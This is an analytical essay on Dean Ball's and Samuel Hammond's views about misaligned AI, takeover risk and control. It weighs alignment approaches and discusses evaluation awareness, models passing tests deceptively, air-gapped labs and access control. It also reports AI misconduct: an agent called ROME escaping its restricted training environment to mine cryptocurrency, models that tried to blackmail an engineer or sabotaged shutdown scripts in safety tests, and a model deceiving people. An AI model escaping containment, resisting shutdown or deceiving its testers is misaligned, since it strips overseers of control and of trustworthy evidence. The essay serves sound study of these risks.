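In the same essay, Ball also writes that malicious use of AI will cause deaths and might cause catastrophes. Yet terrorists face the same obstacles of capital, complexity, secrets and oversight. They do have bodies, bank accounts and friends, which an AI would have to get through other people or do without. If AI can help terrorists overcome the obstacles, Ball needs to explain why it couldn't overcome them for itself. Its lack of bodies and bank accounts is one explanation, but that explanation gets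 weaker as AI systems get robots and money.

### Slow machines, and a society that has handed over its work

In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Ball said another reason to doubt an overnight takeover is that even a brilliant AI needs physical equipment, which owners replace slowly. He noted that the United States doesn't plan to retire some of its nuclear submarines until the 2050s.

Wiblin asked about a country that lets AI make most of its military decisions because human commanders are too slow. A single system that ran most of the armed forces could stage a coup without an uprising, since it would already have the weapons. Ball replied that his time in government had shown him the opposite problem, a military that struggled to adopt AI at all. He thought connecting all its equipment to a common system would take 15 or 20 years, perhaps longer. Wiblin said a government could hand over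 decisions about its submarines without replacing them. Ball agreed, and said that doing so without proper oversight would be unwise. He doubted that a democratic leader would have any incentive to do it, though he found autocracies harder to judge.

Ball also doubts that AI will improve itself explosively. He told 80,000 Hours that AI was already speeding up AI research and would speed it up much more. But he expected a shortage of computing power to limit this speedup for at least five years and quite possibly ten, and he thought researchers had already made many of the easiest improvements. He was very uncertain about what would happen once AI could do all of a researcher's job.

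In the debate with Tegmark, Ball added that earlier technologies had improved themselves too. He said that people use iron to make better iron and computers to make better computers, and that none of these loops has ever run out of control. According to Shapira's transcript, Tegmark replied that people had always been part of the loop and had kept it slow, whereas in a nuclear explosion each splitting atom sets off more with no person in between. The historical record can't settle the matter, because every loop Ball lists had people in it and Tegmark is worried about loops that don't.

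Slow equipment is a good argument against a takeover next month but a weak one against a takeover in 2050. Ball told 80,000 Hours that people will eventually connect AI to many physical systems, and that there will be far more of these connections in 20 years than now. His 0.01 percent estimate had no deadline, and an obstacle that he expects to shrink can't justify the same low figure for every later decade.

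The obstacles shrink because people will want to remove them. The reader who replied to Ball asks him to picture billions of robots doing the physical work while AI systems do all the office work, too quickly for people to follow. In that world an AI already manages the capital, so it doesn't need to raise any. It doesn't have to steal TSMC's knowledge if it runs the factory. The overseers may be other AI systems. In the debate, Tegmark made the same point about robots that build robot factories and no longer need people.

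Ball himself imagines part of this world. He describes a future model, "Claude 10", on which so much American infrastructure depends that life without it is hard to picture. He uses the example to argue that its successor might be harder to align, and he calls for vigilance. But the same dependence also weakens his case that a misaligned successor would fail to take over, because people couldn't easily destroy the data centres if their hospitals and power stations depended on them.

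### Getting rich instead of seizing power

Ball also doubts that a power-seeking AI would choose violence. He told 80,000 Hours that the most successful conquerors of the modern era are businesses, not countries. War kills people, costs money and usually leaves both sides worse off, while trade can make both better off. In his experience, more intelligent beings prefer arrangements that benefit both sides. He therefore guesses that an AI that wanted to gain power and survive would make itself enormously useful.

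In 2024, Ball wrote that humans are prone to violence because they evolved in life-or-death competition, whereas AI systems compete for customers, who won't trust important work to a dangerous product. He also doubted that intelligence makes people hungry for power, since the cleverest people don't run the world.

A reader of that essay replied that few people think intelligence creates a wish to dominate. The more common worry is that an AI could be extremely intelligent and still have harmful goals, because how good it is at achieving goals doesn't determine which goals it has (the orthogonality thesis). Such an AI would take control to achieve its goals, even if it didn't want power for its own sake.

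Getting rich may also be a step toward taking over rather than an alternative to it. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales defines power as something that helps many different agents reach many different goals, and counts acquiring money as one way to gain it. An AI that earned a fortune honestly would have overcome one of Ball's obstacles and could then pay people to help with the others. The East India Company began as a trading business and ended up ruling much of India with its own army.

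Whether trade beats conquest depends on the odds. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, assumes that an AI will rationally attempt a takeover only if it sees a realistic chance of success. A simple version of the choice looks like this:

(chance of success) × (value of winning) > (value of continuing to trade)

In the inequality, a failed attempt is worth nothing to the AI. If the chance of success is 0.01 percent, an attempt makes sense only if winning is worth more than 10,000 times as much as trading. If the chance is 50 percent, winning only has to be worth more than twice as much. Ball's argument about incentives is therefore strong only as long as his argument about obstacles is right, so it gives little independent support to his low probability.

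Ball admits that trade could hide a failure of alignment. He told 80,000 Hours that a world in which misaligned AI creates a lot of wealth would be hard to tell from one in which aligned AI does. People might keep giving more responsibility to a system that was cooperating only because cooperation still served its goals.

### Would a laboratory release it?

In the debate, Ball said he suspected that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Google wouldn't release a model that seemed likely to overthrow the American government, and would call the government instead. Tegmark replied that the makers of thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness, wouldn't have sold it if they had known it caused severe birth defects, but they didn't know. He added that the heads of AI companies had publicly given substantial probabilities of disaster and carried on building.

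Ball replied that nobody can prove a negative, so an honest person can't put the risk at zero, and that people who spend their time thinking about possible dangers tend to exaggerate them. His reply is reasonable, but it leaves open how a laboratory would recognise a dangerous model. A deceptive system would try to look harmless in tests, so the companies could behave exactly as Ball expects and still release it.

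The decision to release a model may also come too late. According to alont, ROME reached outside its restricted environment and took over other processors while its makers were still training it. It only mined cryptocurrency, but it did so before any company had to decide whether to offer it to customers.

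## Can misalignment be solved like an ordinary engineering problem?

Ball accepts that AI can acquire goals nobody intended. In *2023*, he writes that people have probably built many misaligned systems already and will keep building them. He expects developers to deal with these systems as engineers deal with most faults, by finding what is wrong and building a better version. He doesn't expect them ever to finish this work, and told 80,000 Hours that alignment isn't something people will "solve per se", but that they would "muddle through well enough".

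Ball contrasts this with the view of Yudkowsky and his circle, who he says treat alignment almost as a mathematical problem with a definite solution. People who hold that view want the solution before anyone builds a superintelligence. On Ball's view there is no such solution to wait for, so someone who shares it will judge the work by whether each model improves on the last.

### Three problems called alignment

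Ball defines alignment as a system's ability to adhere robustly to a given set of values. Stating the values is hard enough. He takes "be nice to humans" as an example and imagines a robot guarding a children's hospital when armed attackers arrive, then an AI that negotiates for one person against another. Neither can be equally nice to everyone. He therefore divides alignment into three problems:

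- **Technical:** can developers make a neural network adhere to a set of values, whatever those values are?
- **Substantive:** what should the values be?
- **Social:** who gets to choose them, and how far may other people change them?

The argument about AI takeover is mostly about the technical problem. If a system secretly pursues its own goals, its makers have not solved that problem, however wise the values they wrote down. Ball agrees that the technical problem comes first, since the other problems hardly matter if nobody can solve it, but he finds the others more interesting.

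He prefers training a model in moral reasoning to giving it a list of rules. He praises Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises its own answers against written principles. His examples of badly chosen values are xAI's Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" in 2025 after the company told its models to be edgy, and a 2024 Google model that couldn't say whether the conservative writer Chris Rufo was a better person than Hitler. The faults in those answers were obvious to any reader, so they are a poor guide to faults that a system conceals.

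Ball argues that choosing a model's values is expression protected by the First Amendment, so the government may not decide what counts as aligned. This argument is much stronger for the substantive and social problems than for the technical one, because asking whether a model has the values its maker claims doesn't require an inspector to choose any values.

### A powertrain rather than airbags

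Airbags help a driver only in a crash, so a manufacturer that cares only about sales may leave them out if customers don't ask for them. A car can't move without a powertrain, which includes the engine and gearbox, so manufacturers would install one even without a law requiring it.

By the end of 2023, Ball had concluded that alignment was more like a powertrain. He wanted AI to do more and more work for him, including dealing with other people, and for that he would have to trust its judgment. A better-aligned model would therefore be a better product, and companies would compete to build one. He also thought language models seemed easier to align than humans. Since every AI laboratory had people who worried about the problem, he considered it tractable and "on track to be addressed for the coming years".

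Ball limits the claim to the foreseeable future and says nobody knows how well the present methods will work on much more capable models.

Part of his argument has support from the other side, in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* by Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's. Soares compares a trained network to a tangled mess and argues that untangling it well enough to aim it at a chosen goal would also make it more capable. But he guesses that the first big gains in capability would come before the first big gains in alignment. If so, a company that followed the market could take the capability gains and stop before it reached the alignment gains.

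In reply to *2023*, alont objects that Ball confuses alignment with control. Control means preventing a system from doing harm, with filters, monitoring and off switches, whether or not it shares its makers' goals. A company can show a customer that its model refuses to help with a biological weapon, so the market rewards that. According to alont, nobody can yet show that a model is aligned rather than merely behaving well while observed.

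Suppose a firm can choose between two AI bookkeepers. The first has the goal of keeping accurate accounts. The second has the goal of keeping its access to the firm's bank account, and it keeps accurate accounts because that is the best way to do so. Their books are identical for years, and customers pay the same for both. Their behavior differs only once the second bookkeeper could empty the account without anyone stopping it.

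Ball could fairly answer that customers see much more than staged tests, since they use a product for months. They abandon an assistant that deletes their files or lies about having finished a job, so companies do lose customers over many alignment failures. Companies are much less likely to lose customers over a system whose goals happen to match its customers' for now, or one that harms people who aren't its customers.

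alont has an example of the latter that also comes from cars. In the 1920s, oil companies added tetraethyl lead to petrol. It stopped engines from knocking and improved their performance, so it was a sort of powertrain improvement, and it sold well. It also put lead into the blood of hundreds of millions of people. The industry hired scientists to call the levels safe, and American regulators began to phase the additive out only in the 1970s. Trial and correction did work in the end, after half a century of damage. The companies resisted, but the lead itself didn't.

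### What trial and correction requires

Ordinary engineering can tolerate failures when they are visible, survivable and correctable before the next system is built. After an airliner crashes, investigators recover the flight recorder and find the faulty part. The crash kills the people on board, but the airline, the investigators and the rest of the fleet survive. The manufacturer can then change the part before delivering another aircraft.

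*How hard a problem is alignment*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, compares alignment with past engineering projects by the person-years of effort required. It estimates that making AI safe is harder than making steam engines safe was, but probably easier than the Apollo programme. Its author has become less pessimistic over the last five years, largely because of how language models turned out, and guesses that the work is 10 to 20 percent done. This is close to Ball's view of the problem, but the author doesn't expect the work to be finished before superintelligence arrives.

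Ball's approach can handle failures like that of ROME, the agent that mined cryptocurrency during its training. People discovered the mining, and the damage was small. Whether the approach can handle a superintelligence depends on whether people will still discover failures and the damage will still be small.

### Surviving the failure

Yudkowsky argues that developers must align a sufficiently powerful AI correctly on the first try, even though they will have aligned hundreds of weaker models by then. As alont explains the argument, people can switch off and retrain a weak system that turns out to be misaligned, but a strong enough system could prevent that. People therefore couldn't correct the first serious failure in a system that strong. Developers' only practice would come from weaker systems, and they would have to hope that it carried over.

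Nobody knows where the threshold is. alont accepts that muddling through may be right for present systems, but argues that each time a company trains a more capable one, it is betting that the new system won't cross that threshold.

Ball doesn't think alignment has to succeed on the first try, because he argues that intelligence alone isn't enough for a takeover. If even a superintelligence would lack the money, knowledge and freedom from oversight to take over, people will survive its misbehaviour and can try again. His optimism about engineering depends on his argument that a takeover would fail, so the two aren't separate reasons for calm. If a misaligned system has a 10 percent chance of taking control, there is a 10 percent chance that people won't get to try again.

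A more moderate defence of Ball's position, which he doesn't make in *2023*, is that capabilities might rise gradually enough that some systems try to take power and fail before any system could succeed. Those failures would be frightening but survivable, and developers would learn from them. But systems that understood their poor odds would wait, so the warnings would come mostly from reckless or clumsy ones.

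Some researchers who are much more worried than Ball agree with him that alignment has gone well so far. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that one of them, Dalrymple, finds current models more aligned than he had expected, although his range for existential risk starts at 5 percent. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, says in the same article that the field is still working "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet. He and Hubinger agree that the crucial problem will be overseeing systems smarter than humans.

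In an interview recorded in June 2026 by Reed (2026) for the 80,000 Hours podcast, the guest makes a similar point about the companies' plans for controlling superintelligence. He thinks that the plans could work but that nobody has a strong argument that they will, and he has started a nonprofit to research neglected approaches. He expects a "phase shift" as models pass human intelligence.

Ball concedes that the successor to "Claude 10" might be harder to align, because its training data would contain clear evidence that people depend on AI and are less intelligent than it is. He and Leike agree that alignment methods haven't been put to their hardest test, but Ball thinks people could survive if the methods failed.

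### Correcting it before the next system

Trial and correction also take time, and Ball expects developers to have less of it. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (2026), he writes that new models used to appear every six to nine months, and that the interval fell to three or four months after companies learned to train models that reason step by step. If AI takes over much of AI research, he thinks noticeably better models might appear every month or two, and he calls that the cautious forecast.

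Suppose researchers need three months to find, understand and fix a hidden fault. At the old pace, they could finish before the next model was ready. With a new model every month, two more would be out and a third would be due by the time they finished. AI could also shorten the three months if it helped as much with finding faults as with adding abilities. But it is easier to measure whether a model solves more problems than whether it has a hidden goal, and automated researchers will make most progress on what they can measure.

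The people in charge may also understand less of what they are correcting. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026), Ball expects each leading laboratory's effective workforce to grow from a few thousand to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them AI systems, and almost entirely out of public view. To show how strange fast progress might become, he imagines a Bugatti that teaches itself to fly and builds the joystick its drivers now steer with. The drivers can explain what the car did, but they didn't do it. Ball doesn't discuss alignment in that essay, but if the comparison holds, engineers trying to correct such an AI system would be relying on the system's own account of how it works.

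In the second essay, Ball writes that the public relies mostly on "faith in the frontier labs", and that no rule requires anyone to test or explain AI systems that other AI systems have engineered. He counts loss of control among the plausible risks of automated AI research, but he opposes mandatory standards for now because he doubts that officials could write good ones.

He would like independent experts to check whether laboratories do what they say, much as auditors check a company's accounts. These checks would help if a company exaggerated its precautions, but they would help less if a model had fooled its testers, because the experts would correctly report that the company had run its tests and that the model had passed.

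Ball also told 80,000 Hours that a model that updated its own internal settings as it worked would pose a "whole different set of risks" and might need different rules. Today's models mostly stop learning when their training ends, so customers use the same model the company tested. Developers are trying to build models that keep learning on the job. Such a model would be harder to correct because it would keep changing, and engineers might finish examining a version that no longer existed.

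Ball used this uncertainty to explain when a government should act early. His model case was the threat that quantum computers pose to present-day encryption, a threat defined well enough to prepare for. He said the AI Action Plan identifies somewhat similar AI problems, and he named biosecurity and cybersecurity. Ball drafted much of the Plan, but it states government policy, so it can't show how much misalignment worries him personally.

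### When a model knows it is being tested

The hardest condition to meet is that engineers can detect the faults. They can't correct a fault they don't know about, and a deceptive AI system, unlike a turbine, may try to hide its faults.

Tests catch some bad behaviour. alont mentions models that tried to blackmail an engineer in a safety test and others that sabotaged the scripts meant to shut them down. But such tests work only if the model would behave the same way outside them. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" when a model recognises that someone is testing it.

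The ordinary way of improving a model may make it more aware that it is being tested. *where we are on evaluation awareness*, an overview on a forum for alignment researchers, explains that laboratories train their models on evaluations, so the models may memorise particular tests or learn what tests have in common. Training also rewards them for behaving well when they notice a test.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. A laboratory tests 1,000 models, 100 of which have hidden goals. Of the 900 aligned models, 95 percent pass. In the first row, the misaligned models don't recognise the test, and only 20 percent of them pass. In the second, they all recognise it and behave well.

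| Do the misaligned models recognise the test? | Aligned models that pass | Misaligned models that pass | Chance that a model that passed is misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 855 | 20 | 20 ÷ 875 = 2.3% |
| Yes | 855 | 100 | 100 ÷ 955 = 10.5% |

Before the test, each model had a 10 percent chance of being misaligned. Passing lowers that chance if misaligned models don't recognise the test, but raises it very slightly if they do, because a few aligned models fail by accident and no misaligned model does.

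Correcting the models can make this worse. Suppose the laboratory retrains the 80 misaligned models that failed in the first row until they pass. Some may lose their hidden goals, while others may only learn to recognise the test. Both kinds pass, so the laboratory may conclude that its method works.

Experimental evidence suggests that models take testing into account. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn describes an experiment in which his team edited the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. The model behaved covertly more often when the team removed passages in which it had noticed that it might be in a test, and less often when they added such passages to reasoning that had lacked them. Hobbhahn concludes that the models care, at least to some extent, about being evaluated, though he says his team doesn't fully know why the effect isn't stronger.

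This method works only when a model writes down its suspicion, so other researchers look for signs of it inside the network. In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) examined 11 models that anyone can download and found that the depth at which this awareness appears changes with the model's size. A detector that works on a small model may therefore need to be applied at a different depth in a larger one.

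Someone who shares Ball's view could call this trial and correction. Researchers noticed that models recognise tests, found ways to measure it, and are looking for remedies. Drew reports in *AI Evaluators Struggle with Models That Know When They're Being Tested* that they are starting to make progress, which is a good reason not to call the problem hopeless. But the models they have been studying often reveal in plain English that they suspect a test, and a more capable model might not.

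### What Ball has said about deceptive models

Ball says little about deceptive models in his main essays on alignment and self-improvement. *2023* contains his fullest argument that work on the technical problem is on track, but it doesn't discuss models that deceive their makers or behave differently in tests. Neither part of *On Recursive Self-Improvement* discusses them either.

Two of his remarks come close. In one, he admitted to 80,000 Hours that a world with misaligned but profitable AI would be hard to tell from one with aligned AI. This is nearly the same as the objection about the two bookkeepers, but he doesn't ask what it means for his belief that markets will reward alignment.

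His other remark, in *2023*, is that models tend to underrate their own abilities. An employee of a leading laboratory told him that this was common. He attributes it to training data, in which most of the material about AI describes older and weaker models. He is probably right about many cases, but a deceptive system hiding its abilities would also underrate them, so testers need some way to distinguish deception from ignorance.

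Ball's most detailed case that alignment is succeeding concerns Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. In *Heiliger Dankgesang*, Ball (2025) praises the company for training the model to have good character. He describes a long statement of values, apparently written by Anthropic, that the model could reproduce closely without being given the text. Anthropic called the model probably the best-aligned frontier model in the industry. Ball writes of such efforts that "so far, the efforts appear to be working".

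Ball relies mainly on how the model behaves. He finds it cheerful about routine work, careful in its writing and consistent across tasks. When he asked about its statement of values, it picked out a passage about being "genuinely virtuous rather than merely compliant" and said the idea was central to how it wanted to operate. He writes that the model is simply virtuous, without seeming to try, or at least comes closer than any other he has met.

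This is reasonable evidence that Anthropic's training changed the model's behaviour, and the company deserves some credit for that. It is weaker evidence about the model's goals, because a model that was good at deception and had learned the same statement of values could also quote the passage without seeming to try.

Ball also points to the ample documentation that Anthropic published with the model. Anthropic lists evaluation awareness and the capability for sabotage among the things it assessed, so the company was looking for the kind of failure that conversation can't reveal. Ball's essay doesn't discuss what Anthropic found.

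## What do Samuel Hammond and other FAI writers say about misaligned AI?

Hammond wrote about deceptive AI earlier and more directly than Ball did. In May 2023 he wanted the federal government to test large models in sealed facilities and push them to their limits, so that researchers could look for "deceptiveness or power-seeking". He has since become less worried about misalignment, but he still considers superintelligence dangerous and wants more oversight of the companies that might build it.

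### A Manhattan Project for AI safety

Hammond (2023), in *We Need a Manhattan Project for AI Safety*, ranked the worry that a superintelligent machine "might quickly start working against its human creators" above misinformation, job losses and unfair algorithms. He wrote in Politico Magazine that many experts on global risk thought an uncontrolled AI was the most likely way for humanity to wipe itself out, and that some experts feared nobody would ever solve the alignment problem. Much of this was other people's opinion, but he endorsed it, writing under the heading "The threat is real" that experts disagreed only about whether the risks were "unprecedentedly large or literally existential".

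Hammond also took his timing from forecasters on the website Metaculus. Over two years, they had moved their predicted date for "weak" AGI, which can compete with a typical college-educated person on most tasks, from around 2040 to 2026. They expected a stronger version with robotic abilities five years later. Hammond thought such systems could automate AI research, and that the next milestone would be a superintelligence "with unfathomable power".

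The original Manhattan Project employed 129,000 people at its peak, on a problem that nobody was sure they could solve. Hammond's version would do five things:

- bring together the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to disclose their plans in confidence, agree on safety protocols and head off an arms race;
- build government data centres with an "air gap", meaning no connection to outside networks, so that a powerful AI couldn't escape onto the internet;
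- compel the companies to work together on alignment, and to train and test risky models in those data centres;
- let outside scientists study the insides of large models;
- train models for the government's own use, partly as a "hedge against runaway corporate power".

A week later he gave the details in *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023), on the Foundation for American Innovation's blog. He proposed three tiers of risk, modelled on the safety levels of biology laboratories. In the green tier, companies could keep building products with existing models. In the orange tier, a company that wanted a model somewhat more powerful than GPT-4 would have to disclose its plans, accept outside audits and keep the trained model's internal settings secret. In the red tier, companies could carry out the largest training runs only in the government's secure data centres.

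Wright and Hammond discussed the plan in *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety*, a podcast recorded two weeks after that post. The title of one segment, "Let a thousand GPT-4 (but not GPT-5) plug-ins bloom," suggests roughly where Hammond would set the limit.

Hammond wanted the state to run the project because companies won't pay for research that doesn't lead to a product. Everyone would benefit from knowing how neural networks work, but a company that trained a model only to study it would bear the whole cost. As an example of how little anyone knew, he cited OpenAI's use of GPT-4 to explain the neurons in GPT-2, a much smaller and older model. The explanations accounted for at least 80 percent of a neuron's behaviour for only 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, or about one in 300. No company was rushing to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a less efficient network, even though it might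 be easier to understand.

The government could afford it. Hammond put the cost of the original Manhattan Project at $24 billion in today's money and the highest estimate for training GPT-4 at $200 million, so the same budget would pay for 120 such runs. He wanted to spend several billion dollars on models far more powerful than any company could justify commercially. Officials would then learn what these models could do years before the models reached the market.

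### Catching an unfriendly AI in the act

Hammond admitted that the project might accidentally produce the kind of superintelligence Yudkowsky fears, but he preferred to find out under controlled conditions, where "we might catch an unfriendly AI in the act". If alignment was as hard as Yudkowsky's followers believed, he wrote, either everyone was "dead anyway" or the project would provide solid evidence for shutting down AI development.

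He left out a third possibility, in which the AI behaves well until the staff decide it is safe to release. An air gap blocks network traffic but does not stop a deceptive model from passing its tests.

His argument depends on how likely somebody else is to build a dangerous model if the project doesn't go ahead. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the staff have a 50 percent chance of catching a dangerous model in the facility, and that the model has a 40 percent chance of passing its tests and a 10 percent chance of escaping. Suppose also that the whole world stops building such models if the staff catch it, and that the other two outcomes end in disaster. The chance of disaster is then 50 percent with the project, and without it is the chance that somebody else builds a dangerous model. The project therefore halves the risk if somebody else is certain to build one, but raises it from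 30 to 50 percent if that chance is only 30 percent.

In 2023 Hammond thought AGI was close to certain, writing that without an "implausible" worldwide crackdown, "AGI is coming whether we like it or not". That is a respectable reason for going ahead with AGI, but a year later he argued that superintelligence, which is more dangerous, wasn't inevitable.

### The "Ninety-five Theses"

In 2024 Hammond published *Ninety-five theses on AI* in his newsletter, Second Best. The theses are short claims grouped by subject, most with little supporting argument. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who worries much more about extinction than Ball does, went through them one by one in *I Got 95 Theses But a Glitch Ain't One*.

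The first group concerns the frontier laboratories, the few companies that train the most capable models. Hammond supported using the amount of computing power that goes into a model to decide whether its developer must test it for safety and disclose information about it. He called this a temporary measure and "as light-touch and well-targeted as it gets".

Critics often say that such rules protect big companies from small competitors, but Hammond replied that this makes no sense for training runs that cost more than $100 million. If the tests cost $1 million, they add 1 percent to a bill that no small competitor could afford anyway. Mowshowitz agreed and added that people should worry more about failing the test than about its price.

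Mowshowitz also argued that a computing threshold does little harm when it goes wrong, because at worst a company wastes a lot of computing on a poor model and has to test it unnecessarily. This understates the risk, since someone may discover a more efficient way to train, and then a dangerous model can fall below the threshold. Hammond had already written in 2023 that the threshold might have to come down after such a discovery.

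In the next group of theses, however, Hammond called most proposed AI regulations "ill-conceived or premature", and he wanted to pair a few targeted rules with sweeping deregulation of most other industries.

#### Is superintelligence inevitable?

Hammond answered that the "AI wave" is inevitable but superintelligence isn't. He also wrote that creating a superintelligence is "inherently dangerous and destabilizing, independent of the hardness of alignment". On this view, even a superintelligence that did exactly what its owners wanted would be dangerous, so solving alignment wouldn't be enough to justify building one.

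Hammond called a unified superintelligence an "ideological goal", a claim he also discussed on the Future of Life Institute's podcast. He explained this more fully to the Center for Humane Technology in June 2025. Businesses want agents that can do routine office work, he said, and scientists want better weather forecasts and protein models. He saw no big market for a single system vastly better than humans at everything. He said the desire for such a system came from a "messianic" strain in Silicon Valley, among people who hoped to bring about a "sky god", and that the outcome would depend on a handful of chief executives "with a kind of glint in their eye".

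Mowshowitz thought superintelligence would be extremely difficult to avoid entirely, and he wondered how long the leading companies would remain free to choose as the pressure grew. The point about the market also has a simpler problem. A firm that buys an AI agent for its office work will usually prefer a more capable one next year, and so will its competitors. A company could reach superintelligence by selling a long series of improvements, even if no customer asked for superintelligence.

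#### Where superhuman abilities would come from

Hammond didn't expect larger language models to become superintelligent on their own. They learn by predicting the next word of text that humans wrote, and training lowers a penalty called cross-entropy loss. For a single word, the penalty is:

−ln(the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next)

A model gets a penalty of 0.69 if it gave the right word a 50 percent chance, and 0.11 if it gave it a 90 percent chance. Hammond argued that lowering this penalty brings a model up to human level and no further, because it is learning to match human writing. Mowshowitz was puzzled by this, since predicting everything people have written would seem to require at least as much intelligence as the cleverest of them has. Some text might require even more, such as a scientific paper reporting a result that the scientists themselves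 may not have been able to predict.

If imitation stops at human level, another method has to take AI further. In 2024, Hammond expected this to be reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and gets rewards for good results, along with self-play, in which it practises against itself. He also expected reinforcement learning to bring serious dangers of its own, which he thought people had been too quick to dismiss. A system that gets rewards for results can earn them in ways its makers never intended, and that is one of the main ways misalignment could arise.

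Hammond was less worried about speed. He wrote that AGI might "quickly go superhuman" but probably wouldn't "foom", slang for gaining godlike power almost at once. He expected a shortage of computing power and a form of the irreducibility that Ball also relies on to prevent that. Hammond applies irreducibility to how far an AI could improve itself, while Ball applies it mostly to what a finished superintelligence could achieve in the world.

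Hammond's next two theses are less reassuring. In one, he wrote that self-improvement might still produce "dangerously powerful AI systems" on existing hardware. Such a system could do enormous damage without being godlike. In the other, he wrote that slow take-offs "eventually become hard", meaning that gradual progress at some point becomes very fast. Mowshowitz gave the first thesis an 85 percent probability and the second 95 percent.

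#### Dismissing the risk as science fiction

Hammond called it a failure of imagination to dismiss the risks of AGI as "sci-fi". He thought comparisons with the *Terminator* films, in which a military computer turns on humanity, were underrated. Mowshowitz agreed with the general point and said that people should discuss what is physically possible. But he thought the films hurt the case for taking the risks seriously in practice, because opponents find them easy to mock.

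Hammond is right that calling a danger science fiction is a poor argument against it, since video calls and moon landings were once science fiction. But time travel is science fiction too, so a danger's appearance in films isn't evidence for it either.

In another group of theses, Hammond predicted that an intelligence explosion would probably bring down governments even in the best case. That danger comes from AI that follows human instructions, so it is separate from misalignment.

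### What he said in 2025 and 2026

By the June 2025 interview, Hammond sounded much less worried about alignment. Aza Raskin, one of the hosts, said that models were getting harder to control as they became more powerful. Hammond questioned this, saying the biggest language models were "vastly more aligned and controllable" than those of two or three years earlier. Raskin objected that OpenAI's o3 model deceived people a lot more than its predecessors. Hammond replied, "I don't think any of those things are insurmountable."

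Hammond may be right, but he didn't say how anyone would overcome the problem. He had just told Raskin that the industry was rapidly moving to reinforcement learning, which would "open up a whole host of other problems". OpenAI had trained o3 with a great deal of reinforcement learning, so Raskin's example came from the method Hammond had warned about. The improvement that reassured Hammond had taken place largely under the older method.

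Hammond expected powerful AI to spread among many people, with agents "all doing more or less what you ask them". He didn't expect a "singleton", meaning one AI that takes control of everything. He thought there would probably be some "rogue AIs" as well, and imagined one carrying out a ransomware attack or shutting down the Colonial Pipeline, a major American fuel line that closed for several days after a ransomware attack in 2021. He therefore accepts that AI systems may escape control and do serious harm, but a country could survive the incidents he describes.

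He didn't explain what would keep them that small. The number of agents offers less protection than it seems to. If a million agents run on copies of three models, a hidden fault in one model could affect hundreds of thousands of agents at once.

Part of his answer was access control, which means giving each program only the permissions its job requires. A bookkeeping agent, for example, might read invoices but not send payments. Hammond said that with basic techniques like this, people wouldn't need to understand a model's workings almost "at the level of physics" to get the behaviour they want. This approach is sensible, and unlike testing, it limits what a deceptive agent can do even if nobody has discovered the deception. But agents become more useful as they get more permissions, so their owners will be tempted to keep adding them.

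Hammond also thought most of the biggest problems would remain if alignment were solved, because people want different things. He imagined a man who sets an AI on his ex-girlfriend, and the AI keeps copying itself and terrorising her. Hammond doesn't count this as an alignment failure because the AI does exactly what the man asks, and on the narrow definition of alignment he is correct. But if the AI copies itself to places where neither its owner nor the police can delete it, people have still lost control of it.

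Hammond was interviewed in Blaze Media's *The third way* (2026) after Anthropic had built Mythos, its model with advanced hacking abilities. Asked about regulation, he said there were "legitimate concerns" about new biological weapons and about powerful autonomous malware that could hack into a program and "go rogue". He said such things were "difficult to keep in a box". He thought the United States was very fortunate that a friendly American company had developed these abilities first, because the country could repair its systems before other countries had them.

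Mythos also weakens what Hammond had said about access control a year earlier. Software enforces permissions, and Hammond said that Mythos could in principle hack into critical infrastructure. A model that can do that can also get around many of the permissions meant to contain it. Better software would help, and he expects AI to write it, but until then flaws in existing software will limit how well permissions can contain a model.

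The Blaze write-up opens with "the impending AI takeover", its own phrase for the spread of AI through society. None of the remarks it quotes from Hammond describe AI systems seizing power.

### Where he changed his mind

Hammond has partly turned against his best-known proposal. When Daniel Barcay, the other host of the 2025 interview, mentioned Hammond's call for a Manhattan Project for AI, Hammond pointed out that he had proposed one for AI *safety*. He said he had criticized the idea of the government building AI in a "secret black site", which he thought would be "very dangerous" and slower than leaving the work to companies.

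Hammond's distinction is partly fair. In 2023 he wanted a civilian agency to work with the companies and study the dangers, whereas in 2025 he was probably thinking of a military project to win a race. But his 2023 plan also included top-secret government data centres, where he wanted to build models more powerful than any company could justify building. Wanting to study a dangerous model doesn't make it safe, so if a secret laboratory was too dangerous in 2025, it is hard to see why his own would have been safe enough.

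He also came to rely less on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. In 2023 it was the main work he envisaged for the data centres that weren't secret. Two years later he was content to do without a full understanding of AI systems if people could restrict what the systems could access. These positions are consistent, since the research can be useful without having to be finished first. But his emphasis had moved from finding out whether a model is aligned to containing it whether or not it is.

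The most serious tension is between Hammond's views on China and on superintelligence. He told the Center for Humane Technology that his most basic recommendation was always to "do whatever it takes" to keep the United States and its allies ahead in AI. Later in the conversation, he said that so few actors could build a superintelligence in the near term that they should, at least in theory, be able to coordinate, as countries have over nuclear and biological weapons. But a chief executive would have little freedom to stop building it if his government wanted him to do whatever it takes to stay ahead.

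Hammond thinks China is racing to build automated factories rather than superintelligence. He could therefore argue that America can stay ahead in chips, energy and useful AI without building a superintelligence either. This only works if someone can tell useful AI from superintelligence, and the same training run may serve both purposes. In the interview he asked for "more rigorous oversight over AI labs" and more safety rules for powerful AGI, but he didn't say at what point a lab should stop.

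### Hammond and Ball on the five claims

| Claim | Hammond | Ball |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence is likely soon | AGI is "quite near", but superintelligence is a choice | 80 to 90 percent likely within 20 years |
| AI can acquire unintended goals | Yes. Language models have become easier to align, but reinforcement learning will bring new problems | Yes. Developers have probably built many misaligned systems already |
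| It may deceive or seek power | Yes. He named both dangers in 2023 and called deception surmountable in 2025 | Says little about deception, and expects a power-seeking AI to prefer trade |
| It could succeed in taking control | Took the possibility seriously in 2023. In 2025 he expected rogue incidents but no single AI in charge | Almost certainly not, even without AI-specific safeguards |
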